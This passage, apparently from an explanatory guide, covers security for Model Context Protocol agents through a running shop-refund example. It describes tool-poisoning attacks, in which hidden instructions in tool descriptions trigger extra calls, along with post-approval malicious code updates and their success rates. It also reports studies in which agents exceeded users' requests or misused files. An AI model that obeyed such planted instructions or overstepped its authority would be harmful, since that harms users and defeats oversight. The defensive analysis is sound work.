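Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the protocol's own sign-in system optional. That is compatible with the rule on access control for a public weather server that anyone may use. A server holding customer records can't control access without knowing who is calling, so it needs the sign-in system or an equivalent.

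A signed-in caller can reach other users' records if the server accepts any record number the caller supplies. A server may, for example, create a shopping basket and return a number that the model includes in later calls. The specification calls such a number "a name, not a capability", and advises servers to check on every call whether the caller may use it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* suggests storing each basket under both its number and the user's identity, taking the identity from the verified token. The shop's ownership check on B-52 works the same way.

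*Annotations* are a server's own statements about how a tool behaves. There are four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | What it states | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | no |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something | yes |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call is safe | no |
| `openWorldHint` | it deals with outside parties or content | yes |

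Clients that respect the defaults treat a tool without annotations most cautiously. But a client might skip a confirmation because a tool is marked read-only, and an untrustworthy server can mark any tool that way. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this objection when the annotations were first proposed. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog advises clients to keep their real safety guarantees in software that doesn't depend on annotations. According to the post, most clients still treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it.

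Accurate annotations can still be useful. If the shop runs an internal server, it can use that server's annotations to decide which calls need approval. But each annotation describes a single tool, and users routinely combine tools from several servers, so a tool's annotations can't show whether it is dangerous in combination with others.

### Why a token names its recipient

Suppose the courier's server and the shop's accounting service accept tokens from the same login service. A support worker signs in, and the assistant sends the worker's token to the courier with each call. If the accounting service also accepted this token, anyone who broke into the courier's server could use the token to read the shop's accounts in the worker's name.

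To prevent this, a token needs an *audience*, the service that the login service issued it for. The client must name the intended server when it requests a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject any token issued for a different server. The accounting service would then refuse the courier's token, even though it is genuine and hasn't expired. This protection works only if the login service supports audiences, and not all do.

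The specification also forbids *token passthrough*, in which a server forwards the token it received to another service. If the courier's server needs to look up a parcel in a separate depot system, it must obtain its own token for that system instead of reusing the support worker's. If each token has a single audience, forwarding works only when one of the two services fails to check that the token was meant for it.

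*Security Best Practices* gives further reasons for the ban. The depot system might treat the token as already validated by the courier's server when it was not. Its limits and monitoring may depend on identifying the caller, and its logs could record the wrong party, which would make an incident harder to investigate. A thief with a stolen token could also use the courier's server to reach the depot's data.

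A related flaw can occur when an MCP server connects many applications to the same outside service. If the server uses a single identity for all of them, the outside service may have a record of a user's earlier consent and skip the consent prompt when an attacker's application connects. This is another confused deputy, because the attacker benefits from consent the user gave to someone else. The server must therefore ask each user to approve each application separately.

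Even a token issued for a specific server usually works for anyone who steals it and presents it to that server. MCP's maintainers plan to finalise support for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, a standard that makes the sender prove it holds a secret key tied to the token.

### Descriptions that carry instructions

A hostile server can add an instruction to a tool's description telling the model to make another call as well. The effect resembles that of the planted ticket, but the ticket reaches the model only when a search finds it, while the description is in the prompt from the start of every conversation, even if the model never calls the tool. Researchers call this attack *tool poisoning* (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026).

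*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, responded when a tool's description changed after review. All seven used the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and a simple tool for tidying text. Once the tool had passed review, the researchers added a request for an extra call to its description. Depending on the test, this call would disclose a fake password file, place an unwanted order or overwrite a research note.

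The attack achieved its exact aim in 20.2% of tasks on average, but the rate varied widely between programs. Claude Code and OpenCode both showed the model the altered description, yet it made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues suggest that the programs' own prompts may explain the difference. A model that resists hostile descriptions in one application may therefore follow them in another.

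The 20.2% also excludes some damage. In the tests with the research note, the file changed in 42.4% of tasks, but the new text matched the attacker's in only 14.4%. In the other cases where the file changed, the model had usually overwritten the note with tidied text.

When Kan and colleagues submitted the hostile description at the start, a scanner that used a language model to review descriptions before use kept it out in 95 of 105 rounds. A host can also save each definition when somebody approves it, and stop using the tool if the definition changes. The host has to check for changes itself, because a hostile server may not announce them. The saved copy should include the field descriptions and the server's general instructions.

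The shop could go further and write its own description of `track_parcel`, because the host decides what goes into the prompt. But the courier's results would reach the model unreviewed, so the shop would still need its ownership check on refunds.

### Code that changes after approval

A tool's code can also do harm without giving the model any sign of it. In their main experiment, Kan and colleagues had a harmless version of the text tool approved, then released an update with the same name, description and schema. The update still tidied text but also did something harmful whenever the model called the tool. All seven programs ran the new code under the old approval.

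In the test with the research note, the updated tool altered the file in all 700 tasks, and the user still received correctly tidied text in 698 of them. The attack succeeded in all 2,100 tasks across the three kinds of harm. With other models, the fake passwords were disclosed 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and program.

These high rates are not very surprising, because the harmful code was inside the tool and the model only had to make the ordinary call that the user wanted. Training the model to resist injection wouldn't have helped, since there were no injected instructions to resist. Some of the programs asked for confirmation before each call. The researchers' software gave it, but confirming a call doesn't involve checking whether the code behind it has changed.

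The researchers wrote the tools themselves and used fake data, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens to real users. But similar attacks on ordinary software have happened. Kan and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a Linux compression library whose maintainer spent about two years gaining trust before adding a backdoor.

One recommendation is to tie each approval to the exact code that someone reviewed. The host can compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes when the code does, and require a new review if the hash no longer matches. The hash must also cover the packages the tool depends on. This works only for tools on the user's own computer. When a shop uses a tool run by a courier, the courier's code never reaches the shop, so the shop cannot hash it.

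### Servers that anyone can call

In *MCP Security*, published in July 2025, the security company TrendAI reported finding 492 MCP servers on the internet with neither client authentication nor encryption. A few months later, its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* put the number of exposed servers at 1,467. The security company Bitsight separately counted roughly 1,000 servers without authorisation controls, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

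Censys, which scans the internet, found 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 (*MCP Servers on the Internet*, 2026). That total may include many that require a login, so it shouldn't be compared with the 492. Of the 12,520 services, 687 were in a category for controlling computer systems, which includes running commands. Censys also found that 89.4% of the services used the March 2025 version of the protocol, so the rules of July 2026 may take a long time to reach most servers.

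If the shop put its refund tool on an open server, a stranger could bypass the assistant's model and checks, without prompt injection, by sending `tools/call` directly to the server. The server would then issue the refund with the shop's payment key.

The server therefore needs its own sign-in and ownership checks, and its credentials should cover only what its tools need. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a GitHub system where the MCP server can only read and a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes. A server meant for one person's computer doesn't need to be on the network. *Security Best Practices* recommends that it exchange messages directly with the program that started it.

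### Pins, signatures, registries and gateways

Developers have several ways to control which outside tools an application uses. A *pinned version* stays the same until somebody approves another. A *signed definition* carries a cryptographic signature from its publisher. A *registry* is a catalogue that may screen tools before listing them. A *gateway* is a program that sits between the application and its servers and passes on only permitted calls.

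| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | this is the version somebody approved | whether that version was safe; code on a remote server |
| Signed definition | the publisher issued this definition | whether the publisher is honest; the code behind the definition |
| Registry with screening | the submitted version passed a review | later versions, unless it reviews those too |
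| Gateway | the application may call this tool | what the server does with the call |

Pinning would have stopped the updates in Kan and colleagues' experiment, but it also delays security fixes. As a compromise, they tried accepting an update only if the new file was similar enough to the old one. No setting worked. The strictest one they describe blocked all three harmful updates but also 22 of 40 legitimate ones, while a looser one accepted all 40 but also two of the harmful ones. Similarity is an unreliable test because a small edit can do a lot of damage and a useful new feature may need a lot of code.

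Signing the tool's definition wouldn't have revealed the harmful updates, because they didn't change the definition. Signing the code as well would prove who released it, but a dishonest maintainer can sign a harmful update. A signature mainly protects against someone who replaces the tool on its way to the user.

Screening worked well when the code was readable. When the researchers submitted the harmful version at the start, the scanner blocked it in every round. When the scanner also reviewed updates, it blocked 98.3% of the harmful ones. But after the researchers obfuscated the code, which makes it hard to read without changing what it does, the scanner blocked only 6.7%. A different scanner rejected all three obfuscated attacks, but it also rejected all 20 legitimate updates obfuscated the same way. Some companies obfuscate code to protect their intellectual property, so rejecting all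 obfuscated code would exclude some honest publishers.

Running an update in isolation and watching what it does can reveal harm that someone reading it would miss. In 60 such tests, half with harmful versions and half with harmless ones, the researchers' monitor flagged every harmful version and no others, even when the code was obfuscated. It failed on a version written to behave well under test. In a separate trial with long documents, each test took almost two minutes on average.

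A gateway can hide tools that an assistant doesn't need, and it is a convenient place to check arguments. But it would have allowed the calls in the experiment, since the user had asked for the text to be tidied. The unwanted file access happened inside the tool, which a gateway can't monitor.

When a tool runs on the user's own computer, the application can limit the damage by running it in a sandbox. Otherwise, an MCP server has the same privileges as the program that starts it. A text tidier receives its text as an argument and doesn't need access to the network or other files. Without that access, it couldn't have caused any of the three harms in the experiment.

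The shop can't sandbox the courier's server, but it can control what the server receives. Its code can look up the tracking numbers for Ana's orders and let the assistant send only those, without her name, address or anything from the rest of the conversation.

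## Asking a person before a call runs

The shop can use rules to check that order A-17 is Ana's and that she paid 40 euros for it, but not whether her lamp arrived broken. Somebody has to look at her photograph, so the shop may want its assistant to stop and ask a support worker before issuing the refund.

The application can hold the proposed call until somebody approves or refuses it. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes software for personal AI agents that pauses before the call runs, saves the tool's name, its arguments and the reason for the call, and asks the user to approve it. If the person approves, the executor runs the saved call. Otherwise the application drops it and returns a refusal to the model. A support worker may take hours to answer, so the application has to save the conversation too. If nobody answers, the request should expire and count as refused.

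### Which calls, and whose decision

Human approval is most useful for calls that pass the automatic checks but are hard to reverse and depend on something the software can't look up. If the assistant asked about every call, support workers would spend the day approving order lookups. It also shouldn't ask about calls that a rule already forbids, because a tired reviewer might approve them.

A person can also approve more than a single call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan, a set of file changes or a wider permission. Some let the reviewer add comments or changes instead of only accepting or rejecting.

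The user is sometimes the wrong person to ask, since Ana would happily approve her own request for the money from B-52. Surapani and colleagues separate the user's authority from that of the operator, the organisation that runs the agent, which may prohibit what a user requests. Different questions about a refund therefore go to different places:

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
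| Does Ana want money or a voucher? | Ana |
| Did the lamp arrive broken? | a support worker who has seen the photograph |
| Does the order belong to Ana? | the shop's database |
| Should the shop make an exception to its refund limit? | a manager |

MCP's recommendation to ask the user before sensitive operations would settle only the question about the voucher.

### What the approver sees

Suppose a support worker is using the assistant to handle Ana's complaint, with an account that can refund any order. The assistant pauses and displays "Allow issue_refund?" The worker would see the same words for 40 euros on A-17 and for 900 euros on B-52. A more useful prompt would be:

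```
Refund 40.00 EUR on order A-17?

Complaint from:            Ana
Order belongs to:          Ana
Paid / already refunded:   40.00 EUR / 0.00 EUR
Order number came from:    Ana's message at 14:02
Reason given by Ana:       "The lamp arrived broken"
```

If a planted ticket had led the model to B-52, the prompt would show that the order belongs to another customer and that its number came from a support ticket. The shop's code can look up the order's owner in the database and find the number's source by searching the conversation for its first appearance. The code can't determine why the model chose that order, but the number's source is a strong clue.

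Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same point about software releases, where a prompt that only says "Approve deployment" is not enough. Their example prompt for publishing a university quiz specifies the students, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions, and the conditions that must hold before publication.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the display matters. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file it now wanted to send. The tool and the recipient were both permitted, so only the file's history revealed the problem. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

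| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display showed, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two displays.

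Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, but unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work, so reviewers there have less reason to expect one. The consequence statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software behind it detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

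### Approving the exact call

Researchers have defeated the approval steps of coding agents. To fix this, Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a property called *consent integrity*. Software outside the agent must produce the description the person sees, working from the call itself rather than the model's summary. The description must include everything relevant to security. The agent must be unable to alter the display or answer the approval request, and only the approved action may run under the approval. Digital signatures and hardware cryptocurrency wallets already use a similar principle, in which a trusted component displays what the person is about to sign.

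To enforce the last condition, the application can save a hash of the call that the reviewer saw:

```
when asking:     show(call)
                 fingerprint = hash(call)
when approved:   save fingerprint, approver, expiry, used = no
before running:  refuse unless hash(call) == fingerprint,
                   the approval has not expired and used == no
                 set used = yes
                 run(call)
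```

Here `call` contains the tool, the arguments and the customer. If the model changes the amount from 40 to 45 euros after the support worker has approved the call, the fingerprints differ and the application must ask again. As with payments, the application must perform the checks and the change to `used` as one indivisible operation. In a small test, Weng's prototype refused all three altered actions. This shows that the comparison works, but it is little evidence of how a full system would handle attacks.

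A shell command is much harder to describe accurately than a refund with two arguments. Weng's prototype lets a command run without a prompt if it classifies the command as safe. It let through 10.0% of 1,330 documented misuses of ordinary programs, and all of the misuses it let through involved programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, mostly because the program wasn't on the list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed misuses. A shop that gives its assistant a refund tool instead of a general command line avoids most of this problem.

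A call's effect can change after approval even if its arguments stay the same. Suppose the refund tool accepted "latest order" in place of an order number. If Ana places another order while the request is waiting, the approved call would refund the new one. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this *stale consent*. In four simulated settings, approvals tied to the tool, the session or the arguments let through effects broader than the approved one in 7.8% of 1,377 calls proposed by real models.

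The proposed repair, EffectGuard, works out a call's effect without carrying it out and asks a person to approve that effect. Just before execution it works out the effect again and proceeds only if

*E*(now) ⊆ *E*(approved),

meaning that the call will do nothing beyond what the person approved. EffectGuard let through no broadened effects and blocked no harmless calls. Freezing the data at the moment of approval was also safe, but it blocked some harmless calls. The shop can follow the same approach by replacing "latest order" with A-17 before it shows the request, then repeating its ownership and payment checks when the refund runs.

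An approval also needs a duration. Many applications offer "Allow once" and "Always allow", but *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) objects that "Always allow" usually covers the tool with any arguments. A user who always allows a file-reading tool so that it can read source code has also allowed it to read passwords. The paper proposes ConLeash, which turns each decision into a limited rule and asks again when a call falls outside it. For example, a support worker could approve replacements under 10 euros for one customer until the end of the day.

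### What frequent prompts do to people

Most of the evidence on approval habits comes from coding agents. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. These high rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, though people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

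Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They also worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

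Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action still approved those seven 40% of the time. Approval varied by action, and 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user is free to accept a helpful extra.

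Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some later participants only to this group and the prompts people saw depended on their own rules.

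Many people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, agents ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

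An application can reduce the number of prompts more safely by restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because commands that stayed within permitted folders and network addresses no longer needed approval. The user still gets a prompt when the agent tries to leave those limits.

People catch some problems that no rule covers. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones using only their own judgement. Human review is therefore useful, but too unreliable to be an application's only safeguard, so the shop should keep its ownership check even if a support worker reviews each refund.

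### A second model as the approver

A model can review calls without getting tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and file edits within the project run without review. For most other calls, a second model decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A fast first pass flags suspicious calls, and a slower pass rechecks only those. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person.

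Anthropic gave this reviewer the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, and it blocked 937 (89%) of these commands. Testers had refused six of those it allowed, so also requiring a tester's approval would have raised the total only to 943.

The reviewer does less well on errors that look like helpfulness. In Anthropic's March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond the user's request. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

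The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's explanations so that neither can influence its decision. This design makes sense for a programmer working on their own project, but in the shop it would hide the database record showing who owns B-52. If Ana asked for that refund, the reviewer would find that the call matched her request.

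A person may still approve a suspicious call that is passed to them for review. In a third group in Yan's study, a model reviewed the actions first. It correctly sent all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Whether the model knows when to ask

Developers may also leave the assistant to decide when to check with the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this judgement in ten models with 156 short scenarios. In each, a model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect. For example, after a request to clean up generated files, the agent would be about to move a file to the bin in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

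When shown a proposed action, the models agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 51% to 73% of scenarios. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so these figures don't measure errors against a clear standard. Most models responded to the risks. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. But changing the wording of the question also changed one model's rate of acting by 52.5 points.

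Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user. Every model asked less often than it had when only judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed most often with the annotators, went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways. For example, the model had to think of the action itself. Still, a developer who tests a model by asking whether it would seek permission may overestimate how often it will.

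The models did much better when a written policy determined the answer. Three of them scored between 97.3% and 100% on such cases, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. This supports giving models clear rules, although rules this clear can usually go into the application's code. The model's judgement matters most in ambiguous cases, where it is least reliable. Asking the user can still help in those cases. Pochampally cites another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked the user first.

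When Pochampally answered "yes" to a simple request for permission, the model went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. A plain "yes" worked less reliably when the question mixed permission with something else, such as timing or an alternative action. An application-generated approval form with one exact call and two buttons avoids this confusion.

### Delay, undo and logs

An application can also let an action start but keep it from becoming final. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent sees its changes as if they had been made, but the original files stay the same. The agent can't accept its own changes. The user reviews the combined result at the end instead of approving each command.

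YoloFS also shows the agent what each command did and lets it go back to an earlier state. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, the changes remained on hold, so a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from users.

This works because a file system can keep the old version of a file. In the reports with known outcomes that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent. A leaked password can't be taken back, so YoloFS asks before an agent reads sensitive files. An email sent with the shop's `send_email` can't be taken back either.

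| Measure | Can it prevent the harm? | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person or a second model | yes, if the reviewer notices the problem | the refund waits for an answer |
| Delay | yes, if somebody cancels in time | the shop sends refunds to the payment company an hour later |
| Undo | no, but it can reverse some effects | staff reopen an order that the assistant cancelled |
| Audit log | no, but it helps people find and dispute errors | staff trace who approved a refund and why |

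A delay helps only if a person or a program reviews the action before it runs. The shop could use the hour to look for unusual patterns, such as many refunds that followed the same support ticket.

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person and open to challenge afterwards. For a refund, the log should therefore contain the exact call, the information shown to the approver, the approver's name and decision, and the result. The assistant must not be able to edit the log. If Ana disputes a refusal, staff can then check whether the refusal came from a rule or a colleague.

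The shop can also use the log to check whether approvals have become routine. If a support worker approves hundreds of refunds in a row, each within two seconds, the prompts are probably useless. The shop could test this by occasionally inserting fake requests for obviously wrong refunds, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many its staff refuse.
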